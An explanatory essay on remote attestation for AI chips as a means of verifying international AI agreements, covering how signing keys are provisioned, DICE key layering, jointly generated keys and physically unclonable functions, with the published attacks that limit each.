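# Roots of Trust in AI Chip Attestation and Who Must Ultimately Be Trusted

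## What a chip's signature proves and what it takes for granted

In remote attestation, a computing device sends a distant party a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. It is mainly used today in cloud computing, where customers who rent a machine want evidence that it is genuine before they send it anything confidential. AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, now offer it too. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, introduced it with its Hopper generation, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement on the newer Blackwell chips. The hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and the signature can be traced back to the manufacturer.

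If rival states agreed to limit how they train or deploy powerful AI, chip attestation could give each some evidence that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features built into AI chips as one of six ways to verify such an agreement. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware can do this between states. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Part of the difficulty is that a chip's signature is evidence only to someone who already believes certain things about the key, the chip and the companies behind both.

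### One exchange, step by step

Suppose state A has promised to run only approved firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) on its AI chips, and state B wants to check one of them. A is the prover, the party whose chips are under scrutiny, and B is the verifier, the party that needs convincing. The company that designed the chip is the vendor. In simplified form, the exchange goes like this:

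1. B picks a long random number, which cryptographers call a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one, so the hash works as a fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the hash and the nonce together. Signing relies on a pair of linked keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. As long as the signature algorithm holds up, nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.
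4. B checks the signature with the chip's public key and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. B checks the certificate that came with the public key. This is a statement, signed by some other party, that the key belongs to a genuine chip. That party's key may have a certificate of its own, and so on up to a root key that B stored in advance.
6. B compares the hash with a reference value, the expected fingerprint of the approved firmware. If the two match, the chip passes.

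In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how an Nvidia H100 performs attestation, largely by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. Each H100 carries a secret in fuses set at manufacture, and it combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs reports. A report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting. A chain of five certificates links the signing key to Nvidia's root. The checking program replaces the root certificate it receives with its own stored copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate is no longer valid, and fetches the reference values from another Nvidia service.

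Nvidia therefore designed the chip, vouches for its key, keeps the list of withdrawn certificates, signs the firmware and publishes the fingerprints that the firmware should match. This is not a problem for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but five certificates give a state that doesn't trust Nvidia no more assurance than one would.

### What B has to assume

A valid reply proves only that somebody with access to the private key signed this hash after B sent this nonce, and any further conclusion is an inference.

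The nonce stops A from replaying an old report, made when the chip was running the right firmware. But it shows only that the signature is recent. A device may have taken its measurements long before it signed them, for instance when it started up, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for attestation.

The signature means something only if the private key is secret. If A had a copy of the key, A could use an ordinary laptop, with no AI chip involved, to sign whatever hash B hopes to see. Birkholz and colleagues note that the same problem arises in the factory, where the keys that protect the installation of other keys must also come from a secure source.

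The certificate is trustworthy only if the certifier is honest. If a certifier agreed to certify a public key whose private key was stored on a government server, a program on that server could pass as a genuine chip.

Trusting the hash requires more assumptions, because B never sees the firmware and has only the chip's own report of it. The circuit must match the designers' drawings, without extra logic that returns the approved hash whatever the chip has loaded. The design software that turned those drawings into a manufacturable layout must not have been compromised, nor must the compilers that produced that software. Nobody can have opened the package to read out the key or rewire the chip. And the people who handled the chip in the factory, in transit and in the data centre must not have been working for the other side.

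B also relies on the reference value. A match shows that the firmware is the file B expected, which is little help if B does not know what the file does. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many attestation standards, accepts in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that an opaque hash is meaningless where a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software. The group says a hash gains meaning when it is backed by an audit or a public copy of the code.

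The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, which includes more than the part that signs. Chips start up in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control, but nothing measures the first. Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" for components like this, which generate no evidence about themselves, so somebody has to vouch for them. A component is "trusted" if others rely on it, whether or not it deserves that reliance.

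On an AI server, the trusted computing base is large, and outsiders can see little of it. Nvidia's protected mode works only with a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and Gu and colleagues note that a break-in there also undermines the AI chip's protection. They also tried to find out how much of an H100 stays exposed to its host computer in protected mode. Nearly all of their roughly four million reads across the chip's control registers returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values, and no public documentation explains what each register does. This is no sign of a backdoor, but it shows that even a capable team with the chip in hand can rule out little without the vendor's documents.

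Even if all these assumptions hold, the exchange covers only the chips that B knows about, and a firmware hash alone does not identify the AI model the chip is running. Baker and colleagues sketch how approved firmware could then sign records of each workload, but they list recognizing disguised models and data as an unsolved problem.

### Who might be cheating, and for whom

Ordinary commercial attestation faces a milder threat, because the customer trusts the vendor and worries about the cloud operator or an intruder on the operator's machines. According to the Trusted Computing Group, having a vendor separate from the operator makes collusion less likely, though cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. The commercial threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside, because, according to Gu and colleagues, they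 are difficult and will probably ruin the chip. That argument is fair for a rogue technician but much weaker for a government that has its own laboratories and thousands of chips it can ruin.

A state cannot treat any company in a rival state as independent. Baker and colleagues consider cases where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all collude under a coordinated government effort, so a verifier cannot trust one of them to monitor another. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies. In the worst case, the verifier aims to steal the prover's model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model), code and training data. Harack, Trager and colleagues note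 in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would make each state both a prover and a verifier.

A conspiracy of that size needs many people to keep quiet, which is one reason Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their six approaches. But the hardware's security record gives reason for pessimism. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its and AMD's technologies of this kind. If individual researchers keep finding vulnerabilities, intelligence services probably can too. Some products have improved; the start-up protections of iPhones are far harder to defeat than they were in the mid-2010s. But ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, judges that confidential computing, the family of chip features to which this sort of attestation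 belongs, cannot secure an entire system on its own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would keep data confidential from every state.

B fears that the chip will return the approved hash while running something else for its owner, whereas A fears that it will leak secrets to its maker or shut down on a hidden signal. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. If B designed and built the chip, B could believe its signatures, but A would have a rival's electronics inside its most sensitive data centres. If A built it, A would lose that worry, but B would learn nothing from the signatures. Unilateral trust, where one party relies on a device, is therefore much easier to get than mutual trust, where both rivals rely on the same one. The problem extends to much simpler equipment than AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that even a power sensor could contain hidden functions for espionage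 or sabotage.

The fears are not quite symmetrical, however. Stolen data has to leave a building that A controls. Cankaya relies on this, arguing that a compromised monitoring device would still need a covert channel to the outside, which A can look for. Because that channel can have very low bandwidth, his design bars the devices from sending timestamps, whose last digits might carry hidden data. A false attestation needs no covert channel, because it travels in the reply that B asked for.

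### The cheat who does not want to be caught

Perfect security at every link looks hopeless against an opponent this strong, but a weaker goal may be enough if the opponent cares about exposure. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced such a goal for cryptographic protocols. Earlier work had mostly assumed either participants who follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or participants who will do anything. A covert adversary falls between the two, because it is willing to cheat but not if it is likely to be caught. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many business, political and diplomatic settings well.

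Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch the adversary with probability at least ε × *p*. In one of their constructions, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one at random, checks them, and uses the last one. With three copies and a matching setting elsewhere in the protocol, ε is 1/2, and with ten it is about 9/10.

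Much the same logic applies to inspecting hardware. If a fraction *f* of a large stock of chips has been altered and B inspects *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% of chips are altered, 300 inspections give about a 95% chance. This assumes that inspecting an altered chip always reveals the alteration. If it does so only one time in ten, the chance drops to about 26%, and if the inspection method cannot detect the alteration at all, inspecting more chips won't help. A flaw hidden in the shared design is especially difficult to detect because every chip has it, so there may be no clean chip to compare with.

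Cankaya applies the covert model to AI agreements: cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. He also names two weaknesses. First, a state can rehearse its attack in secret on a replica of the system and use it only once it works reliably. Second, a failed check does not reveal its cause, which might be fraud, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so a cheat may be able to plead malfunction. In the basic covert model, the honest party cannot prove to an outsider that cheating took place. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate of cheating that the victim can publish and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party, but no comparable certificate exists for a suspicious transistor.

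Aumann and Lindell also assumed that a covert adversary weighs the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating. A government that expected a decisive advantage from secret AI work might therefore accept a risk that would deter a company.

### Three grades of assurance

What B can do about an assumption matters more than how plausible it sounds. Using only its own computers and the data it already holds, the verifier can check that the nonce is right, that the signature is mathematically valid, and that two hashes match.

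B can check other things by sampling or with the other side's cooperation. A might let inspectors take randomly chosen chips to a laboratory, or the vendor might hand over the firmware's source code. These checks give B a probability, and its reliability is limited by B's access and instruments. Harack and colleagues similarly distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery, from cooperative verification, in which the prover takes an active part. They consider unilateral methods of limited use for finding out what a rival computes.

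B has to accept the rest on faith, because no inspection it can carry out would settle the question. For example, if a key was made outside the chip, B can search for copies, but finding none does not prove that nobody kept one.

An assumption can change grade when the tools improve, or when the verifier is a different state with its own chip factories. Researchers also disagree about how to grade some assumptions, most importantly the one about the circuit itself. Baker and colleagues propose stripping a random sample of chips layer by layer, scanning them and comparing the scans with the disclosed design, though they describe each step as technically ambitious. Cankaya classes every information-processing chip that the relying party did not make and assemble domestically as "always untrusted, even if inspected". He cites experimental hardware Trojans (malicious changes hidden in a circuit)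 that altered only the trace impurities that set a transistor's behaviour, without adding components or changing the layout. If he is right, B has to take the circuit on faith however many chips it takes apart, whereas if Baker and colleagues are right, whether B can check the circuit depends on laboratory capacity and on how many chips and drawings A will hand over.

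## How a secret key gets into a chip

A chip's signatures are worthless if someone has copied its private key, so B has to ask how the key got into the chip. A chip usually stores one long random number, the device secret, and computes its signing keys from it each time it starts, as the H100 does. Anyone who copies that number can compute the keys, so B needs to know who has had access to it since it was created.

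CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is a good example because the consortium publishes both the design and a guide to the factory procedure. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a small block of circuitry that companies can build into data-centre chips to measure firmware and sign reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that a prominent proposal for AI governance hardware recommends Caliptra or OpenTitan, a similar open design, for its security processor.

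### Made outside the chip or inside it

The first option is to generate the secret outside the chip and then load it. In the factory, a hardware security module, which is a hardened computer for generating and guarding keys, produces a random number, and a test machine passes it to the chip. The module, its backups, the test machine and its logs could therefore all hold a copy, as could anyone who runs these systems.

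Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, faced this problem with monitoring devices for nuclear safeguards. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes two generations of these devices. Staff loaded keys into the first generation by hand, so the keys could be stolen before they reached the device. The second generation made its own signing keys and kept the private keys inside.

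Testing a chip cannot reveal whether someone has copied its secret, because the chip behaves the same either way. B can audit the factory's security module or watch it being destroyed, but this rules out only some of the places a copy might be.

A chip can store the secret in fuses, however the secret was made. Fuses are tiny elements that a chip can change once and never change back, so they keep their value without power. Someone who opens the chip may be able to read them under a microscope, so Caliptra encrypts the stored secret and decrypts it only inside the hardware, at startup. CHIPS Alliance describes the decryption key as a "class RTL key". RTL is the source code of a circuit, so this appears to be a key that a whole class of chips shares and that their designer could know. The encryption would keep the secret from a factory worker who had only the fuse values, but not from a factory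 and a designer working together. The Caliptra threat model excludes attacks that open the package.

The second option is for the chip to make the secret itself, with a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. (Some chips instead derive a secret from tiny manufacturing variations in their own circuitry.) In Caliptra's version, startup code reads 512 random bits and sends them to the fuse controller, and factory equipment runs the process that burns them into the fuses. The chip then derives a key pair and exports only the public key for the vendor to certify, so if all goes well, nobody ever sees the secret.

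But the factory still controls the chip while this happens. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a tester moves each chip through a one-way series of states, from raw silicon through testing and manufacturing to production. The chip burns in its secret during the manufacturing state, when a password-like token that the tester loaded earlier can reopen debugging access to the chip's processors. A well-designed chip keeps its secret hidden during debugging, but B would have to trust the circuit to do so. CHIPS Alliance calls security during manufacturing critical but leaves it outside the specification, so each vendor decides on the safeguards that matter most to B.

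The random number generator may also be rigged. Becker (2013) showed how to sabotage the design of the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which runs a cipher on two 128-bit registers. Becker's modification fixes one register and all but *n* bits of the other, so the output depends on only *n* random bits. With *n* = 32, the output still passed the randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The altered generator also passed the chip's built-in self-test, according to the researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*.

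Thirty-two bits allow about 4.3 billion values. If a chip drew its device secret from one such seed, a saboteur who knew the constants could try every value until one produced the chip's public key. B might notice this by looking for repeated public keys. If 100,000 chips had the flaw with the same constants, there would be about a 69% chance that at least two shared a key. A cleverer saboteur would avoid repeats, for example by having the chip encrypt its serial number with a hidden key and use the result in place of a random number. With a good cipher, every chip would get a different secret and no statistical test would find a pattern, but anyone with the hidden key could compute every secret.

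Generators also fail by accident. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) describes a programming mistake in the Debian operating system, discovered in 2008, that left affected machines choosing a common type of key from fewer than a million possibilities. So even if B found weak keys, A could plausibly blame a bug.

### One secret, many keys

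Using the device secret directly would be dangerous, because any software that read it could impersonate the chip from then on. A standard called DICE, for Device Identifier Composition Engine, limits the secret's exposure to a brief moment at startup. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. After a reset, the engine hashes the first piece of code that the chip is about to run.
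2. It combines this hash with the device secret, using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
3. It blocks access to the device secret until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
4. It starts the first code and hands over the result of step 2, the compound device identifier (CDI).

The recommended version of step 2 is

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

where UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, H is a hash function, and HMAC is a standard function for mixing a secret key with a message. The standard also allows H(UDS || H(FMC)), where || means joining two strings end to end, but the Trusted Computing Group notes that this gives only about half as many bits of security.

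Later stages can repeat the step. In Caliptra, the first firmware stage mixes its own secret with a hash of the next stage, passes on the result and withholds its own secret. Leaving out details such as debug settings, which Caliptra also mixes in, the rule is

*s*ₙ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ₙ, H(codeₙ₊₁))

Each stage derives a signing key from its own secret and cannot work backwards to an earlier one.

To see what one changed byte does, suppose the first code were just the word "hello". SHA-256, a common hash function, turns this into a string beginning 2cf24dba. For "Hello", the string begins 185f8db3. HMAC then has a different input, so the CDI changes completely, and so does every later secret and key. A changed byte elsewhere has different effects:

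| Where the byte changes | Factory identity key | First-stage key | Second-stage key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First firmware stage | same | new | new |
| Second firmware stage | same | same | new |
| The DICE engine itself | same | same | same |

The factory identity key stays the same throughout because Caliptra derives it from the device secret before measuring any firmware.

This helps B a good deal. If A replaces the approved firmware, the replacement never receives the approved firmware's secret, so it cannot sign with the approved key. B doesn't have to rely on the firmware to report its own hash honestly. (Legitimate updates change the keys too, which matters for recovery after a leak.)

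However, the last row of the table is a weakness, because the engine does not measure itself and the manufacturer can update some versions. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that B has to trust the engine and whatever protects its update process.

Layering also doesn't help if the device secret has leaked. The formula is public, and the hash of the approved firmware is B's own reference value. If A had a copy of the device secret, it could put the secret and the hash into the formula on an ordinary server and obtain the approved firmware's key, whatever the real chip was running. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges in its definitions that the device secret "may be known to the manufacturer or owner", depending on how it was installed, and those are the parties B suspects in an AI agreement.

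### A key that two rivals make together

If B doesn't trust any one party to make the secret, several parties could each contribute to it. Commercial designs do something like this. The buyer of a Caliptra chip can burn in up to 32 bytes of extra randomness, and the chip derives a second identity key from these bytes and the device secret. A thief who took only the device secret cannot compute this key. But the buyer here is A, who would know any bytes it added and would need only the vendor's copy of the device secret to compute the key. OpenTitan also mixes in a secret for the owner, but OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* specifies that the chip's maker installs it, so the owner makes no independent contribution.

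In a stronger scheme by Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, a device takes random values from an outside "entropy authority" and proves that its key includes them, without revealing the key. The device can use several authorities in case one is dishonest. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster version for USB security keys. The user's browser contributes randomness, which prevents the device from using a preloaded secret key.

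The following version for two rival states is only an illustration, adapted from these protocols. To keep the numbers small, secrets run from 0 to 10, and sums of secrets are reduced to their remainders after division by 11. The public half of a secret *s* is the remainder of 2^*s* after division by 23. Real systems use numbers of around 256 bits. At that size, nobody has a practical way to compute a secret from its public half on today's computers.

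1. A picks 4 and B picks 8. Their public halves are 16 and 3. Each state publishes a hash of its public half plus some random padding, which commits it to the choice without revealing it.
2. The chip picks 6 and publishes its public half, 18.
3. Each state reveals its public half and gives its secret number privately to the chip.
4. The chip adds the secrets: 4 + 8 + 6 = 18, which leaves 7. This is the private key, and its public half is 13.
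5. Anyone can multiply the three public halves, 16 × 3 × 18 = 864, and divide by 23. The remainder is 13, so this must be the chip's public key.

If A's vendor rigged the chip to always pick 6, A would know the 4 and the 6 but not the 8. With full-sized numbers, A would be no closer to the private key than a stranger. The scheme therefore protects B against a copied factory secret and a rigged generator, as well as an accidental fault.

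If the circuit ignored B's number, its private key would be 4 + 6 = 10, and its signatures would match the public key 12. B expects 13, so B would notice. The commitments prevent a dishonest chip from waiting for the states' public halves and then choosing its own half so that the product matches a private key A already has.

B gets this protection only because it can compute the public key itself. If the states instead fed random numbers into the chip and the chip hashed them together, the circuit could ignore both numbers and use a preset secret, and nobody could tell. Caliptra has an option that combines the chip's random bits with a value from the factory, and mixing in B's number this way would have the same weakness. DICE keys are also derived by hashing, so a jointly made key would probably have to be a separate key that signs the DICE keys.

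Getting B's number into the chip is also difficult, because if A controls the wires, A can read it on the way in. B could encrypt the number, but only with a chip key that B already trusted, and the purpose of the procedure is to create such a key. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues assume that the device and the authority have one early exchange that the adversary cannot observe. For B, that might require a room and a cable under its own control, probably at the factory.

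The scheme also fails if the chip leaks the result. The chip holds the private key, 7, and if it sends this to A, B's contribution was worthless. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues don't try to defend against a fully hostile device, since it can always publish its own key. Dauterman and colleagues go further and prevent the device from hiding data in its signatures. They acknowledge it could still leak information through the timing of its replies, or by refusing one request at a chosen moment, which would convey about ten bits over a thousand requests. More seriously, a malicious device could reveal all its secrets to someone who holds it and enters a "magic input". Their design does not address this case, which arises for a USB key only if somebody steals it, whereas an AI chip in A's data centre is always in A's hands.

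Treaty researchers have also tried combining contributions from two sides. In Sandia's fourth-generation safeguards monitor, the device and the inspectors' computer each generate half of a shared encryption key, though the inspectors supply both machines. An older Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, chains together separate authentication channels instead of using a joint key. Each party has to trust only the part it contributed, and a forgery would require all the parties to collude. But the paper assumes that the data-collection system works and addresses only later tampering, so its method doesn't protect against a sensor rigged to report false data.

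### When the designer is also a suspect

Researchers on AI verification have written more about what key management must achieve than about how to achieve it. Baker and colleagues list it among the extra challenges that arise when the verifier distrusts the chip's designer. Keys must be generated securely, and the designer, who normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, could use that authority to install malicious code. To address the firmware problem, Baker and colleagues suggest revoking the designer's signing key and perhaps transferring the authority to the verifier. They are optimistic that both problems can be solved, but they give no procedure for generating keys securely. Revoking the signing key also wouldn't help if a device's secret had already been copied, because the secret is stored in fuses and the chip cannot replace it.

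*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that prove their location and treats extraction of the private key as the main security issue. One remedy it describes is an enclosure that makes the chip destroy itself if someone tampers with it. This would protect a key that was still secret when the enclosure was closed, but not one that somebody had already copied in the factory.

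Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, come closer to addressing where keys originate. A FlexHEG puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip to check compliance. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this processor should ideally have a secure random number generator and be open to audit by parties who distrust its designers and manufacturers. The paper suggests publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A small processor should be easier to check than a whole AI chip; Coram and colleagues make the same point about simple electronics in safeguards monitors. But the scans would have to detect sabotage like Becker's, which altered the impurities in transistors.

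*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds international oversight of production to ensure that new devices are built and configured correctly. This seems the most promising approach to the key problem, because B's inspectors could be present when each chip generates its secret key. They could contribute a random number to the process and record the public key before the chip left the building.

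It would not help with the AI chips already in data centres, which received their secrets without B present. Unless those chips can safely take new keys in the field, B must either trust that nobody kept a copy or insist on replacements. Baker and colleagues warn that replacing chips that have flawed security features could involve millions of them.

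## Keys and fingerprints from manufacturing variation

A secret is harder to steal from a chip that never stores it. Some chips therefore recompute their device secret at every start from tiny differences between their transistors that the factory cannot control. A circuit that does this is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. According to *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010), nobody, not even the manufacturer, should be able to reproduce these differences exactly. A PUF therefore seems to suit B, which distrusts the manufacturer.

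### The start-up pattern of memory cells

Commercial PUFs mostly use static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast type of memory found on nearly every chip. An SRAM cell holds one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The loop has two stable states, and when the power comes on, small differences between the transistors push the cell towards one of them. Most cells start in the same state every time, but a few are so evenly balanced that electrical noise determines the result.

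Engineers judge such a fingerprint by the share of bits that differ between two readings. Ideally, two readings of the same chip are identical (reliability), and readings of different chips differ in 50% of their bits, like two series of coin flips (uniqueness).

In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), Wang, Selimis and colleagues, who work for the PUF vendor Intrinsic-ID, switched 16 small circuit boards on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. In *PUF for the Commons* (2023), Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch measured 708 devices in a French research testbed, most of which had already run for thousands of hours.

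| Measurement | Wang and colleagues | Kietzmann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between readings of one chip | 2.5%, rising to 3.0% after two years | about 6% |
| Difference between chips | about 47% | about 48% |
| Min-entropy per bit | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Ageing causes the rise over two years. Holding a bit slowly weakens the transistor that favours it, so the cell becomes more balanced. Temperature has a larger effect. Kietzmann and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the difference rose from 6% to 10% at −40°C and +80°C.

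Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. If the attacker's best guess is right with probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p*, so a fair coin flip has one bit. An SRAM cell has less, partly because the chip's layout biases each cell position towards the same value on every chip. Someone who has measured many chips of one model can therefore guess another chip's pattern better than chance.

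### From a noisy reading to a stable key

A key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to remove the noise. The standard method is a fuzzy extractor, which *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) defines as a pair of procedures. The first takes a reading *w* and produces a key *R* and helper data *P*. The second takes a later reading *w*′ and *P*, and reproduces *R* as long as *w*′ differs from *w* in no more than a set number of bits. The helper data can be public, because *R* still looks almost perfectly random to someone who has seen *P*.

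One common version works like this:

1. At enrolment, when the chip takes its first reading *w*, it picks a random codeword *c* from an error-correcting code.
2. It stores *P* = *w* ⊕ *c*, where ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree.
3. At a later start, it reads *w*′ and computes *w*′ ⊕ *P*. The result is *c* with a few errors.
4. It corrects the errors to get *c*, and computes *c* ⊕ *P* to get the original *w*.
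5. It hashes *w* to produce the key.

Suppose the code has just two codewords, 000 and 111. Three cells read 101 at enrolment and the chip picks 111, so the helper data is 010. At the next start the last cell flips, so the reading is 100. Combining this with the helper data gives 110. Two of the three bits are 1s, so the chip corrects 110 to 111 and combines that with the helper data to recover 101.

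But the helper data reveals part of the original reading. Anyone who sees 010 knows that the reading was either 101 or 010. This narrows eight possibilities to two, which reduces the entropy from three bits to one. Dodis and colleagues proved that, in general, a code that spreads *k* bits over *n* bits reduces the entropy by at most *n* − *k* bits. A 128-bit key would need 384 cells with this code.

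That calculation assumes that each cell is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, but on the boards that Wang and colleagues tested, 62.7% of cells started as 1. If the helper data is 000, the reading was either 000 or 111, and with this bias an attacker who guesses 111 is right about 83% of the time. Averaged over all possible helper data, each group of three cells has only about 0.54 bits left, so a 128-bit key would need around 710 cells. The *n* − *k* rule guarantees only about 0.02 bits per group, because it subtracts two bits from the roughly 2.02 that the three cells start with. Koeberl, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes*, called this the repetition code pitfall, though later researchers found the rule too pessimistic.

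Three copies also correct too few errors. If 2.5% of bits flip, a key made from 128 groups would be wrong at about one startup in five. Kietzmann and colleagues combined repetition with a stronger error-correcting code. With the same amount of starting randomness, the key had 182 bits of entropy without repetition, 144 with five copies and 82 with thirteen. They chose five because fewer copies failed too often.

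Another option is to use only the most stable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects cells this way, and at its strictest settings no more than one bit flipped, so a much lighter error-correcting code is enough. This approach requires extra memory and a separate selection for each chip.

### Delay circuits and machine learning

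An SRAM fingerprint is a single long value that stays inside the chip. Other PUFs can respond to an enormous number of inputs, called "challenges". If B recorded some responses before the chip left the factory, it could later send the same challenges and compare the results, without needing a certificate or signature.

The best-known design is the arbiter PUF, in which two electrical signals race along parallel paths through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals stay on their paths or swap. The answer is 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages, there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, far too many to record.

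However, the circuit is simple underneath. Each stage adds a small delay difference, so the answer is

*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄)

where each *w* is a fixed property of the chip and each *x* is +1 or −1, which anyone can work out from the challenge. An attacker needs to estimate only about 64 numbers, and every observed answer narrows them down.

In 2010, Rührmair and colleagues used a standard machine-learning method to predict the answers of simulated arbiter PUFs. After training for 0.13 seconds on 2,555 challenges and their answers, the program predicted new answers with 99% accuracy. A real arbiter PUF of this size repeats only about 95% of its answers when the temperature and voltage change, so the program was in a sense more reliable than the chip. Similar attacks later worked nearly as well on real chips.

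Designers responded by combining the outputs of several arbiter circuits into one answer. With six circuits, the same researchers needed 200,000 answers and 31 hours of computing, but still reached 99% accuracy. Adding more circuits also makes the answers noisier, which limits this defence. In 2014, *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* reported attacks on designs with up to 16 circuits, using power and timing measurements as well. In 2015, Becker, who had earlier sabotaged the design of Intel's random number generator, built a software clone of a commercial PUF-based radio tag, and the test software accepted it as genuine.

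Newer designs have often been broken too. In *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) list one design published in 2018 and broken in 2020, and another published in 2020 and broken in 2024. They point out that good scores on randomness tests are weak evidence that a design resists prediction. They instead calculate how predictable an unseen answer is from the answers already known, without depending on any particular attack program. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) makes the more modest demand that designers report how many answers an attacker needs, as well as the accuracy the attack reaches.

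Some designers still report success in resisting machine-learning attacks. In *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026), the best of five machine-learning programs predicted only 53% of bits correctly, barely better than guessing. That is encouraging, but several designs that were later broken had also resisted the attacks known when they appeared.

A stronger defence is to hide the raw answers. Rührmair and colleagues accept that if the chip hashes its answers before releasing them, an attacker who cannot open the chip cannot build a model. *InterPUF* (2026), a design for multi-chip packages, also scrambles the challenges and never releases raw answers. But A, which holds the AI chip permanently, could open it and probe the signals before they are hashed. B would also have to trust the circuit that hides the answers, though part of the appeal of challenges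 and answers was that B could check them itself.

### Copying a memory fingerprint

Machine learning of this kind does not work on SRAM PUFs, because knowing one cell's value is very little help in predicting its neighbour's. Attackers have to read the cells, and several have. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits on a finished chip, to make a second chip produce the original's exact start-up pattern. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013) cloned SRAM PUFs without opening the chip, by exploiting the fact that memory briefly keeps its contents after losing power. Their attack worked on both implementations they tried.

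For remote attestation, A wouldn't need a second chip, because the start-up pattern and the public helper data are enough to compute the signing key.

The designers mainly reply that a PUF gives an attacker less time to steal the key. A thief who opens a switched-off chip finds only the helper data, because the key exists briefly after each start and the chip can then erase it. Oren and colleagues also proposed countermeasures to their attack. Like Caliptra's threat model, the analysis by Kietzmann and colleagues excludes attacks that open the chip, so it offers little assurance that a PUF would withstand an attack by a government.

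Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues found in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that designers usually assume opening a chip destroys its fingerprint, but seldom verify this. An attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM pattern. Vendors want a fingerprint that survives heat and ageing, but such a fingerprint tends to survive tampering too. PUFs built into a protective enclosure, by contrast, are meant to change when someone opens it. The review's example of reading a pattern with a laser used a chip with much larger features than an AI chip has, so the same attack would be harder on a modern processor.

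### Who reads the fingerprint

Even an unclonable PUF would leave most of B's original problem unsolved. Helfmeier and colleagues divide a PUF system into the physical variation, the circuit that turns it into bits, and the logic that uses those bits. Only the variation is beyond the manufacturer's control. The other two parts are ordinary circuitry, and B sees only their output.

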